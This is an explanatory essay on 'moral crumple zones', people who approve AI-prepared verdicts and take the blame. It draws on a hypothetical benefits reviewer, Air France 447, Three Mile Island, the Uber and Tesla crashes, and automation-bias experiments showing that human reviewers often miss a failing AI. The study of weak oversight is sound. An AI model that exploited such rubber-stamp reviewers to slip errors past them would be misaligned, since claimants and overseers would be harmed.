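# Moral crumple zones in AI oversight: people who approve AI verdicts and take the blame for them

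## The moral crumple zone and the person who approves an AI's verdict

A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over what the system did. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term in the mid-2010s, with pilots, reactor operators and the safety drivers of self-driving cars in mind. It also fits people who approve decisions that an AI has prepared.

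In a hypothetical case, Ruth works for a benefits agency where software reads each claim, compares it with payroll records and drafts a decision and a letter of reasons. Ruth must approve each decision before it goes out, and her name is at the bottom of every letter. She gets 200 of these a day, which leaves two minutes and 24 seconds for each if she works eight hours without a break. One letter refuses a man housing support because the software counted a payslip twice. He falls behind on the rent and loses his flat. The file his lawyer requests contains an approval, a time stamp and Ruth's name.

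The software's draft is a verdict, an AI output that settles a case or proposes to settle it. Ruth is a ratifier, a person whose approval the verdict formally needs before it takes effect, whether or not she can shape it. If she rejects or changes a verdict, that is an override. This arrangement is usually called "human in the loop". *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) distinguishes it from having a human "on the loop", who supervises and steps in only when necessary.

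### Elish's definition

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how responsibility may be "misattributed to a human actor who had limited control" over an automated system's behaviour. She had presented an earlier version at the We Robot conference in 2015, according to her acknowledgements, and posted a preprint in April 2016.

The term comes from a car's crumple zone, the front section that folds up in a crash to absorb the force. Elish suggests that the human in an automated system may similarly bear the brunt of the moral and legal consequences when the system as a whole malfunctions. But unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technical system, "at the expense of the nearest human operator". If the agency records the wrong refusal as Ruth's mistake, the error doesn't count against the software, and nobody has to reconsider the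 decision to buy it or the quota of 200.

Elish wrote of "limited" control, which means the person has some. She acknowledges that the operators in her own cases, at a nuclear plant and in an airliner cockpit, made errors that worsened the accidents. Ruth may be partly at fault too, since she could perhaps have opened the payslips and spotted the double entry. The problem is that one person takes a disproportionate share of the blame for a result that many people and a piece of software produced together. Elish allows that a person can end up in this position by accident or by design.

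This is why she calls the moral crumple zone "more than just the articulation of a scapegoat". Elish is describing a structure that steers responsibility towards the operator before anyone looks for a culprit, whereas a scapegoat is picked after the event. Her example is autopilot certification. An autopilot counts as working correctly so long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so if things go wrong after that, the pilot is the only part left that can have malfunctioned. A contract could have the same effect in an office. If the agency bought software that "recommends" while staff "decide", then on paper every wrong refusal is a human error by definition, and Ruth could be blamed without anyone intending it.

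Elish acknowledges some of the idea's limits. She wrote about cultural perceptions of blame, mainly American ones, and set legal liability aside, although her definition mentions legal responsibility. She still expects these perceptions to influence formal proceedings through press coverage and accident reports, and she worries that people who believe they are at fault may not use their legal rights.

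Elish also does not think every automated system produces a moral crumple zone. She expects them mostly in the immediate aftermath of a highly publicised accident, while news coverage is shaping the public account. None formed around the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, in part because investigators had spent months on the causes before the public heard of the overdoses. A wrongly refused claim rarely makes headlines and tends to surface slowly, so by Elish's conditions Ruth is less likely than a pilot to end up in a moral crumple zone. The file might still direct blame at Ruth, as news coverage can at a pilot, because anyone who opens it sees an approval with her name on it. This extends Elish's idea to a different setting and needs its own evidence.

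### Cause, blame, liability and answerability

Calling Ruth "responsible" could mean several things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that responsibility overlaps with accountability, liability, blameworthiness, role-responsibility and causality. We need to distinguish four of these in Ruth's case.

Without Ruth's click, the letter would have stayed in the queue. It would also have stayed there, or said something else, if the vendor had tested the software on duplicate payslips or if a manager had set a quota of 40. Ruth, the vendor and the manager all causally contributed to the harm, but that alone doesn't put any of them at fault.

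Blame is the judgment that somebody did wrong, and the resentment or censure that comes with it. Somebody is legally liable if the law requires them to pay or punishes them. Either can occur without the other. For example, the agency might owe the man compensation while Ruth owes him nothing, but her supervisor, the man and the local paper might still blame her.

Answerability is the duty to explain and justify an outcome to the people it affects. An official can owe an explanation without having done anything wrong. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that people often confuse responsibility with liability, and names the philosophers Helen Nissenbaum and Arthur Kuflik among those who put answerability at the centre. Ruth's position is most awkward when it comes to answerability, because the letter presents her as the person who can explain the refusal,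 and all she may be able to say is that the software found too much income.

Much bad reasoning about cases like hers moves from one of these to the next without the argument each step needs: she clicked, so it was her fault, so she should pay. Elish's concept describes a mistake about the second, blame.

### When nobody seems responsible

Matthias raised an older, opposite worry in *The responsibility gap* (2004), which starts from the principle that people can justly bear responsibility only for what they control. The operator of an ordinary machine can learn from its manual what it will do. This gives her control of it, so she is responsible for the results when it runs as specified. If it departs from the specification, the manufacturer is responsible.

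Machines that learn are an exception to the rule, because their behaviour changes while they are in use. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss a meeting and losing his firm a lot of money. The operator did not steer the lift, and the manufacturer could not have predicted what it would do after weeks of adjusting to the building's traffic. Matthias calls such cases, in which nobody has enough control to take on the responsibility, the responsibility gap. He mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap look wider than it has to be, because, as he points out, a society can use insurance and taxes to cover losses for which no one is at fault.

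Matthias and Elish both start from the fact that no single human is in control any more, but they describe different injustices. In a responsibility gap, the man who lost his flat has nobody to hold responsible, while in a moral crumple zone he holds Ruth responsible. One can turn into the other, and Elish writes of operators who "absorb" responsibility when such gaps open. But a crumple zone can also form without a gap. If the vendor knew about the payslip fault and shipped the software anyway, the vendor deserves the blame, but Ruth may still be the one who takes it.

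Philosophers dispute whether true responsibility gaps exist. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, deny that AI inevitably creates "ethics sinks", their term for constructs in which responsibility dissipates. They attribute these sinks to design decisions about the technology and the institution. They also describe Max Weber's account of bureaucracy, in which officials give up much of their discretion and in return carry little or no blame for decisions that follow the rules. Ruth has given up the discretion, since the software writes the drafts and the quota sets the pace. But her name is on each letter, so it is doubtful that she is protected from blame in return.

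Matthias considered the job of approving an AI's verdicts in a footnote. He wrote that, for a system that diagnoses lung cancer from biopsy images, the "trivial solution" was to have a human expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He dismissed this because the machine was meant for places that had no expert, and if every machine could have a controlling expert, nobody would need the machine.

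Institutions have since widely adopted the trivial solution. By 2023, more than forty government policies required some human oversight of algorithmic decisions (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, *Humans in the Loop*). Matthias seems to have assumed that checking a verdict costs about as much as reaching one. Two minutes and 24 seconds of Ruth's time costs far less than deciding a claim from scratch, so the agency can afford both her and the software. Such a short check is also a reason to doubt that she is the controlling expert he had in mind.

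A related term is "liability sponge", which Elish and Hwang (2015) used in *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, a history of responsibility for autopilots, for an operator who absorbs liability for actions spread throughout a system. Crootof and colleagues say that a liability sponge only absorbs liability, while a moral crumple zone does so to protect the system itself and the remote people who designed, programmed, manufactured, bought or deployed it. They apply "moral crumple zone" even to people who rightly carry responsibility, so their usage is broader than Elish's, which requires the blame to be misplaced.

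### What the human is there for

Whether Ruth is a safeguard or just someone to take the blame depends on why the agency put her there, and agencies rarely say why. Crootof and colleagues found nine possible reasons for keeping a human in an automated decision. They specify the powers that person needs for only some of the reasons. The other entries in the last column come from applying the same reasoning to Ruth.

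| Role | Purpose | What Ruth would need |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch factual errors, fit the decision to the individual, counteract bias | Power to change the verdict, the underlying documents, time |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it breaks down | Authority to halt it, and enough practice to decide claims unaided |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that make the decision legitimate | Insight into how the software reached its result, but no power to change it |
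| Dignitary | Show respect for the person whom the decision affects | Real attention to the claimant |
| Accountability | Give others someone to hold liable or to censure | For fair blame: power, information, judgment and time. For a liability sponge: presence |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risks | A signature |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Permission to be slow |
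| "Warm body" | Preserve a human job | A place on the payroll |
| Interface | Link the system to the people who use it | Contact with claimants, and the ability to translate for the software |

One person often fills several of these roles, but the roles require very different things. A reviewer who is there to correct errors must be able to change the result. For a liability sponge, Crootof and colleagues write, "perhaps their mere powerless presence is enough". An agency that wants only a liability sponge can therefore save money by not giving the reviewer training, time or access to the payslips. From the outside the two jobs look the same, because both come with the same title, the same approve button and the reviewer's name on the letter.

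A real case in Michigan resembles Ruth's. The state's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS that, without human involvement, flagged people for fraud, sent them questionnaires, and garnished the wages and tax refunds of those who didn't respond. The questionnaires often went to mailboxes that people didn't check. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found an error rate of 93 percent. When a human reviewer was involved, 44 percent of the fraud findings were wrong. After a class action, the state promised to involve a human in every fraud determination.

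Those figures are some evidence that reviewers help. But they come from ordinary operations, and the claims that reached a human may have differed from the rest, so the gap between 93 and 44 percent doesn't reliably measure the reviewers' effect. The 44 percent matters more for Ruth, because it means close to half of the findings were still wrong even with a human reviewer.

Official job descriptions are little help in telling which of these roles a person fills. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are stand-ins, though they offer no count, and they expect designers to be reluctant to admit that anyone is there as a liability sponge. They give the example of a motor vehicle office clerk who has to face an angry customer but can't change the outcome, and can only say "that's all the computer will let me do." They want regulators to state the person's role, or make designers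 state it, so that others can check whether the person has the powers to match. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) is more critical of the label itself, listing "human-in-the-loop" among the ways in which liability moves to users and contractors while AI providers disclaim responsibility for later harms. The paper draws its parallels from Chernobyl and from aircraft and car crashes, so how common this is in office work remains an open question.

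### From verdict to blame

Ruth's case has five steps: the AI produces a verdict, a human approves it, the institution acts on it, harm appears, and people assign blame. The steps are the same when the verdict concerns an AI's own work. An engineer who relies on another AI's summary to certify AI-written code as safe is in Ruth's position, with the added difficulty that an AI also prepared the evidence.

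The people who act early have most of the control. By the time a claim reaches Ruth, the vendor has built the software, the agency has bought it and a manager has set the quota. Whoever assigns blame works backwards. The lawyer starts from the lost flat, goes back to the letter, and finds Ruth's as the first human name. To get further back, to the manager and the vendor, he has to decide that her approval doesn't settle who is to blame.

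## What aviation and other automated operations showed about blame

Air accident investigators also start from the harm and work backwards, but they have far more evidence than the lawyer with Ruth's file. Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Search teams took 23 months to recover the flight recorders, which held two hours of cockpit sound and 1,300 kinds of measurement. Elish made the flight one of her two main cases, and the evidence is good enough to check how much control the pilots really had.

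### Air France 447

The Airbus A330 had left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with three pilots. The captain went to rest about three and a half hours into the flight, while the autopilot flew at 35,000 feet, according to the final report of the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency. He left two co-pilots in the cockpit without clearly saying which one was standing in for him. The one at the controls was 32 and the less experienced of the two.

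Some minutes later, ice crystals blocked the Pitot probes, the small tubes that measure airspeed. The speed on the left-hand display dropped from about 275 knots to 60. The autopilot and automatic thrust control switched off, and the flight computers changed from "normal law" to "alternate law". In normal law the aircraft cannot stall, even if the pilot holds the stick all the way back, but in alternate law the pilots get only a warning. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift, and the remedy is to lower the nose.

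The screens listed the consequences of the fault, but the computers had no message for its cause, a disagreement between the speed readings. The co-pilots noticed within 11 seconds that they had lost the speeds, but neither called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure. The one flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, losing speed. His colleague asked him several times to descend. Forty-six seconds after the autopilot switched off, a continuous stall warning began and lasted 54 seconds. Neither man mentioned it, and the pilot flying applied full thrust and pulled back again.

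It stopped at about the moment the captain returned, although the stall was now far worse. The wings were meeting the air at more than 40 degrees and the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. To prevent false alarms, the computers disregard the angle sensors when all the measured speeds are below 60 knots, and without a valid angle there is no warning. So when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the speeds became valid again and the warning came back. When he raised the nose, it stopped. The BEA found that he responded to the returning warning by pulling back at least twice. The recordings end four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot switched off. (Elish counts four minutes and 20 seconds from the freezing of the probes.)

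The pilots of Flight 447 made serious mistakes, which are hard to reconcile with any account of them as blameless victims of a computer. They made the decisive errors before the captain came back to the cockpit, and during that time the stall warning sounded for 54 seconds without a break. The BEA thought it was doubtless too late to recover by the time he returned, so the warning's stopping and starting mostly confused a crew that had already lost the aircraft.

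But when the BEA looked at earlier incidents with iced probes, it found that other crews had also repeatedly failed to apply the airspeed procedure and had tended to treat the stall warning as false. It concluded that another crew might well react to the first warnings as this one did. Neither co-pilot had any in-flight training in flying by hand at high altitude. They had practised stalls in a simulator at low altitude, knowing the warning was coming. If many trained people make the same mistakes under the same conditions, the conditions explain those mistakes better than any one pilot's character does.

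Airbus, Air France and the safety authorities had known about the icing and exchanged a good deal of technical information about it. They considered the risk under control because the pilots had a procedure to follow. The European regulator had confirmed that the failure was severe but decided not to make new probes mandatory. Airbus and Air France had begun to replace them anyway, and the first aircraft was refitted on 30 May 2009, two days before the crash. This handling of the icing problem resembles Ruth's office more closely than anything that happened in the cockpit does. An organisation can tolerate a known fault for a long time if someone has the job of dealing with it.

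When the BEA published its findings in July 2012, American news outlets mostly led with the pilots. Elish cites a CNN report that used the investigators' phrase about a loss of "cognitive control" and did not mention the probes, which Airbus already knew were a problem, until the second half.

### How the pilot becomes the part that failed

Aviation rules make this reading easy. Under a US regulation, 14 CFR 91.3, the pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to" the operation of the aircraft. The wording has stayed the same for decades while autopilots took over most of the flying, and Elish reports that courts have consistently relied on it to decide who is liable. She cites the history of autopilot litigation she wrote with Hwang for the observation that "pilot error" has long been a catch-all explanation for crashes. In 1974 Jerome Lederer, a leading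 figure in accident investigation, argued that the label didn't explain why an accident had happened, and proposed more specific ones, such as pilot error induced by the design of the aircraft.

There is a good case for the rule, because somebody in the cockpit has to be able to decide without asking permission. The same regulation lets the pilot depart from other flight rules in an emergency, so the pilot gets real power along with the responsibility. Ruth's signature makes her responsible without giving her that kind of power. The rule is American, so for a French flight it only illustrates the general approach. It also fits Flight 447 awkwardly, since the captain, who would be the final authority, was out of the cockpit for the minute and a half in which his co-pilots lost control.

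Certification has a similar effect. The autopilot on Flight 447 worked correctly by the certifiers' hand-over standard, since it switched off and an alarm sounded when the speeds disagreed. According to the BEA, even the probes that iced over met requirements stricter than the certification standard. An engineer could have checked much of the aircraft part by part and found that each part met its specification. The failure was in how the parts and the crew worked together, which Elish points out no certificate covers. The BEA also found that certification assumes a crew with appropriate training, but that nobody had defined a method for checking whether a training programme was appropriate.

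One weakness in her argument is that the American guidance document she cites covers small aeroplanes, and the A330 is a large airliner. The document shows how certifiers reason, but it isn't the standard Airbus had to meet.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described the pilots' predicament in 1983 in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper mostly about industrial plants. She observed that designers automate because they think the human operator is unreliable, then leave the operator whatever tasks they can't work out how to automate. The operator's remaining job is to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

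Automation makes people worse at both taking over and monitoring. Experienced operators who rarely run a plant by hand gradually lose the skill to do it, yet they have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge also cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. Her last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the most spending on training.

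Bainbridge also wrote about checking decisions, which is closer to Ruth's work. If a computer makes a decision because it can weigh more factors faster than a person can, the person can't verify in real time that it did so correctly. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. It is not quite impossible for Ruth, who could add up a man's payslips if she had the time, but it might be for a reviewer whose software weighs thousands of variables.

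Flight 447 fits Bainbridge's account, except that the co-pilots may never have had the skill they needed. Elish repeats the suggestion that lost skill was a main reason the pilots couldn't recover from the stall, and the BEA cites an internal Air France review that found the flying skills of some long-haul pilots poor. But the BEA's main complaint is that airline pilots hardly ever fly by hand at cruising altitude and that training doesn't make up for it. If the co-pilots had never learned to do this, a refresher course wouldn't have helped them.

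### Three Mile Island and the Therac-25

Elish's other main case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A relief valve jammed open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level in the core, so the operators inferred it from the level in a separate tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the uranium in the core melted.

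Two weeks later the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. The early coverage treated the managers better than they deserved, because they had chosen not to shut the reactor down even though the clogged pipe that started the accident had been giving trouble for weeks. A presidential commission later put much of its emphasis on the design of control rooms. But it still wrote that the equipment was good enough that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been a minor incident, which makes sense only if "equipment" excludes the control room that misled the operators.

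The blame for the Therac-25 accidents went to the manufacturer. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the mid-1980s. If a technician typed certain commands quickly, the machine delivered a dose while the screen indicated that it had not, so the technician would give another. Patients sued the manufacturer, and the *New York Times* put "Computer Mistake" in its headline.

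No moral crumple zone formed partly because the public heard of the overdoses only after a delay. Elish gives two more reasons. The technicians could learn of the fault only from patients' complaints of pain. And the machine plainly did something its designers had not intended, whereas at Three Mile Island and on Flight 447, in her view, the system performed as designed, although a valve had jammed at Three Mile Island. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner's 1993 investigation of the Therac-25 suggests a further reason. The physicist and the technician at a hospital in Texas practised the keystrokes until they could produce the fault at will, and it is hard to keep blaming a technician for a mistake when she can show that the machine makes it.

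A single counterexample is weak evidence for general conditions, but they suggest a mixed outcome for Ruth. Anyone would call counting a payslip twice a defect, and somebody could reproduce it. But she could have found the error by opening the file, whereas Therac-25 technicians had no such way to find that machine's defect.

### Two crashes on the road

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road with her bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. Authorities were still investigating the crash when Elish published. Television stations repeatedly showed footage of the safety driver glancing down just before the impact. Within days of the crash, the Tempe police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. Two months later, a preliminary report by the National Transportation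 Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, described how the car's software had misclassified Herzberg. Uber's set-up had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking.

The NTSB's final report, in November 2019, found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software never recognised her as a pedestrian and made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The driver had been looking at her phone, and the board still named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its weak supervision of drivers and its lack of measures against complacency, the decline in attention that occurs when a machine nearly always works.

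Only the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, faced criminal charges. In March 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber, which had already settled with Herzberg's family. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez had more control than the pilots of Flight 447. She needed only to look up, so some of the blame was fair. But it was disproportionate, because Uber had built a job that consisted of watching a car drive itself for hours, and Bainbridge had already explained why people do such monitoring badly. Companies could foresee this problem. Elish notes that Google's engineers had changed the direction of their programme after concluding that they couldn't reasonably solve the "handoff problem", in which a car drives itself until something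 difficult happens and a person has to take over.

Tesla took a different view and proposed in 2015 that drivers approve each automatic lane change by clicking the turn signal, which would have made them ratifiers in almost exactly Ruth's sense. Elon Musk insisted that drivers could not yet "abdicate responsibility".

Ten years later, in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami divided that responsibility between the driver and the manufacturer. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Tesla's Autopilot on, when he dropped his phone and reached for it. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 the jury put 67 percent of the fault on McGee and 33 percent on Tesla. It awarded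 $129 million in compensatory damages, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and another $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla contested the verdict.

The jury found McGee twice as much at fault as Tesla, but ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the families. Whether the driver or the company "took the blame" therefore depends on whether blame is measured by the percentages of fault or by the money.

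### The conviction of Air France and Airbus

The French criminal case over Flight 447 went furthest in blaming the companies. It took 17 years and looked likely to fail for most of that time. Investigating judges dismissed it in 2019, as Airbus (2026) pointed out after losing. In 2023 a Paris court acquitted both companies of manslaughter. According to Boursorama's *Crash du Rio-Paris* (2026), that court found imprudence and negligence and held the companies liable in civil law, but saw no certain causal link between their faults and the crash. Prosecutors had asked for the charges to be dropped, but then appealed against the acquittal.

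On 21 May 2026 the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026), the city's appeal court, convicted both Airbus and Air France and fined each €225,000, the maximum. Airbus had argued that the pilots' errors were the only cause and broke the causal link between its conduct and the deaths. The judges rejected this argument. They found that Airbus had underestimated the danger of the probe failures and hadn't properly informed the airlines, and that Air France had trained its pilots inadequately and paid too little attention to repeated icing incidents. Associated Press' *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing after Airbus, Air France guilty* (2026) cites the news agency's earlier finding that Airbus had known about problems with this type of probe since at least 2002.

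The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said that the pilots had done everything they could and that nothing could be held against them. This is compatible with the BEA's list of wrong control inputs, because the court did not rule out piloting errors. It treated the pilots' actions as contributing to the crash but didn't blame the crew for them, given how poorly others had prepared them for such a complex failure.

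The court went on to call the companies "solely and entirely responsible", as AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) reports. This seems too strong, because the regulator that had declined to require new probes also seems to bear some responsibility, though it was not on trial. The pilots were also dead, so the judges could clear them without deciding anyone's sentence. Both companies have announced appeals to France's highest court, so the conviction isn't final.

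### How well the cases support the idea

Elish's claim is about blame in the period just after a well-publicised accident. These outcomes would refute a broader claim that blame always ends up on the operator, since courts in Miami and Paris held the company responsible and patients' lawyers pursued the manufacturer of the Therac-25. Her narrower claim fits the evidence better, including the early headlines about Three Mile Island and the police chief's remark in Tempe. The American coverage of Flight 447 also fits, although it came three years after the crash, when a full investigation was already available.

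These cases don't show how often moral crumple zones form. Elish chose famous accidents in which operators had made visible mistakes, and presented them as illustrations of a dynamic, not as a sample. A fair test would take a large set of automation failures, including unremarkable ones, and record whom the press, the employer and the courts blamed at each stage.

She also says that a moral crumple zone protects the technology, but the evidence from aviation is mixed. The Associated Press notes that the crash led to new rules for airspeed sensors and changes in pilot training. Press coverage of the pilots did not keep the old probes in use, probably because aviation has permanent investigators who keep looking for causes after the public has found someone to blame. A benefits agency has no such investigators. If the man's lawyer looks no further than Ruth, the software may well go on counting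 payslips twice.

Automation has made flying much safer overall, as Elish acknowledges in a footnote, so none of this is a reason to remove autopilots. But safer flying doesn't make it fair to blame pilots for failures they had little chance of preventing.

### From the cockpit to the desk

Some of what happened on Flight 447 could happen in much the same way in Ruth's office. The pilots learned that protections were gone but not why. Similarly, Ruth sees that the software found too much income, but perhaps not which payslips it counted. If she hasn't decided a claim from scratch for two years, she is probably slower to notice an odd one, and a colleague who joined after the software came in may never have learned to spot one. Evidence from pilots doesn't show how quickly office workers lose this skill.

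Nobody could have given the co-pilots more altitude or another five minutes, whereas Ruth's two minutes and 24 seconds come from a quota that a manager could change at any time. She can also put a doubtful letter aside, ask a colleague or telephone the claimant, none of which a pilot in a stall can do, so she has less of an excuse for any single mistake. The manager has less of an excuse too, because the manager is responsible for the shortage of time.

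Ruth also has no physical controls that could make things worse. The co-pilot's stick inputs turned a brief loss of speed readings into a stall, and the operators at Three Mile Island switched off pumps that were working. When Ruth approves a wrong refusal, she leaves the software's mistake unchanged. It is therefore hard to argue, as people did about the operators at Three Mile Island, that everything would have been fine if she had not intervened.

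The co-pilots at least knew that something was wrong, because the autopilot switched off, alarms sounded and the display showed absurd speeds. Ruth gets no alarm, because the software has not detected any fault. The letter that causes a man to lose his flat arrives in her queue with the same layout as all the others that day, and its reasons are stated just as confidently.

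## Why reviewers approve wrong machine outputs

Ruth could have caught the double-counted payslip by opening the file, even without an alarm. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied why people accept a machine's wrong output even when the right evidence is in front of them. They call this automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself.

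It leads to two kinds of error, which Linda Skitka defined in *Automation*, a report for NASA from the late 1990s. A person makes a commission error by following an automated instruction without verifying it, or despite contradictory information. An omission error happens when a person misses a problem because the machine failed to detect it. Ruth made a commission error when she approved the man's refusal. It would have been an omission error if the software had overlooked a supplement he was entitled to and Ruth had sent the letter without noticing. Omission errors are probably harder to guard against, since nothing in the letter would prompt her to look.

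### The flight-simulator experiments

In one of Skitka's experiments, 80 students operated a simplified flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They also pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could be wrong, and that the gauges and map were always right.

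The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

Even so, students who had the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. An organisation that looked only at the total would be right to install the aid, but it would also introduce mistakes that people hardly ever made before.

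Skitka then tested some remedies on another 144 students. Some worked in pairs, some were told they must verify all of the aid's output, and some saw the word "Verify" next to each of its directions. None of these measures significantly reduced commission or omission errors. Teaching students about automation bias and how to avoid it reduced commission errors from an average of 3.84 out of six to 2.59, but had no effect on omission errors. A likely reason is that a wrong instruction can remind people of the warning, while nothing prompts them to remember it when the aid fails to alert them.

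Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also ran simulator experiments with airline pilots, who represent professionals better than students with a few minutes' practice and nothing at stake. The pilots made both kinds of error, and when they later described their decisions, they were also likely to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared. A reviewer who approved a wrong output may therefore sincerely but mistakenly tell investigators that she checked it and saw confirmation.

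### Why training and experience don't remove it

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed studies of automation bias and of complacency, the lapse in monitoring that Uber had failed to guard against in Tempe. Novices and experts showed both. Practice didn't eliminate complacency, and neither training nor instructions could prevent automation bias. This is consistent with Skitka's finding that even her best-trained students followed more than two of the six wrong instructions.

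Parasuraman and Manzey explained both effects largely through attention. People have only so much of it, and they become complacent when other tasks compete with watching the machine. Training can teach a reviewer what to look for, but it doesn't give her more attention. Expertise may even make it easier to justify looking elsewhere, if part of being an expert is knowing what usually needs no checking.

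A reliable machine makes this worse. Suppose Ruth checks her first 500 letters thoroughly and finds nothing wrong. She concludes that checking is a waste of time, and for those 500 letters it was. If she then starts to skim, the next few hundred will probably be fine too. If one of them is wrong, she may not hear about it for months, if ever. Her habit of skimming is therefore reinforced, and the fewer errors the machine makes, the fewer reasons she has to go back to checking thoroughly.

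Feedback might not be enough to stop reviewers from approving wrong outputs. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports that physicians, like other people, struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

### Physicians with a failing AI

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether professionals notice that a machine is breaking down. They asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI on each. They told the participants that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in validation, but they had scripted its advice to get worse after every ten recordings.

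| Recordings | AI's advice correct | AI's mistakes | Physicians' final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 90% | 1 false alarm | 81% |
| 11–20 | 60% | 3 false alarms, 1 missed abnormality | Above 60%, but below their unaided level |
| 21–30 | 50% | 3 false alarms, 2 missed abnormalities | Above 50%, but below their unaided level |
| 31–40 | 0% | 5 false alarms, 5 missed abnormalities | 58% |

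For the last ten recordings, the researchers paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something had broken. There were only two possible answers, so anyone who realised that the AI was now always wrong could have scored 100 percent by reversing its advice. Instead, the physicians agreed with it about 42 percent of the time.

Afterwards, only six of the 48 (12.5 percent) mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 (37.5 percent) said they had noticed.

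Half of the physicians had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's, and could then revise it. Researchers call this "cognitive forcing", and many have proposed it as a remedy for automation bias because it makes reviewers think about the case before the machine can influence them. Schlicker and colleagues expected it to help, but it didn't. On the last ten recordings, physicians who had answered first got 52 percent right, compared with 65 percent for those who had seen the AI's advice first. Each group had only 24 people and their scores varied widely, so this is weak evidence that answering first does harm, but it doesn't support the idea that the technique is a dependable safeguard.

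The unaided first answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, so the physicians hadn't lost the ability to tell normal sounds from abnormal ones. But their confidence in those answers declined sooner than their trust in the AI. They then changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. They seem to have taken the disagreements as evidence that they themselves were wrong.

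The physicians had some reason to defer to the AI. Suppose an AI is right 96 percent of the time, a physician is right 80 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree on a choice between two options, the AI is right in six cases out of seven. Deferring to it is therefore sensible as long as it is still that accurate. The physicians could not have learned from any single disagreement that its accuracy had dropped. They would have had to notice that disagreements were becoming more common while they were also listening to patients' hearts.

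The experiment has several limits. It took place in a laboratory, without patients or other clinical information, and the AI deteriorated much faster than a real one probably would. Schlicker and colleagues also can't separate the effect of the AI's wrong advice on the last ten recordings from the effect of the mismatched pictures. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, doubts that a claims assessor who approves fifty outputs a day would do better than these physicians, who at least knew they were in an experiment. That is a guess, and the tasks differ. Recognising a heart murmur takes trained perception, whereas Ruth can check a payslip by arithmetic, although she has to doubt it first.

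### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's influence on clinical reasoning, describes a radiology experiment that found a larger effect. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, using the standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

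When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from about 80 percent to 20 percent. It fell less among very experienced radiologists, from 82 percent to 46 percent, but they still got more than half of these cases wrong.

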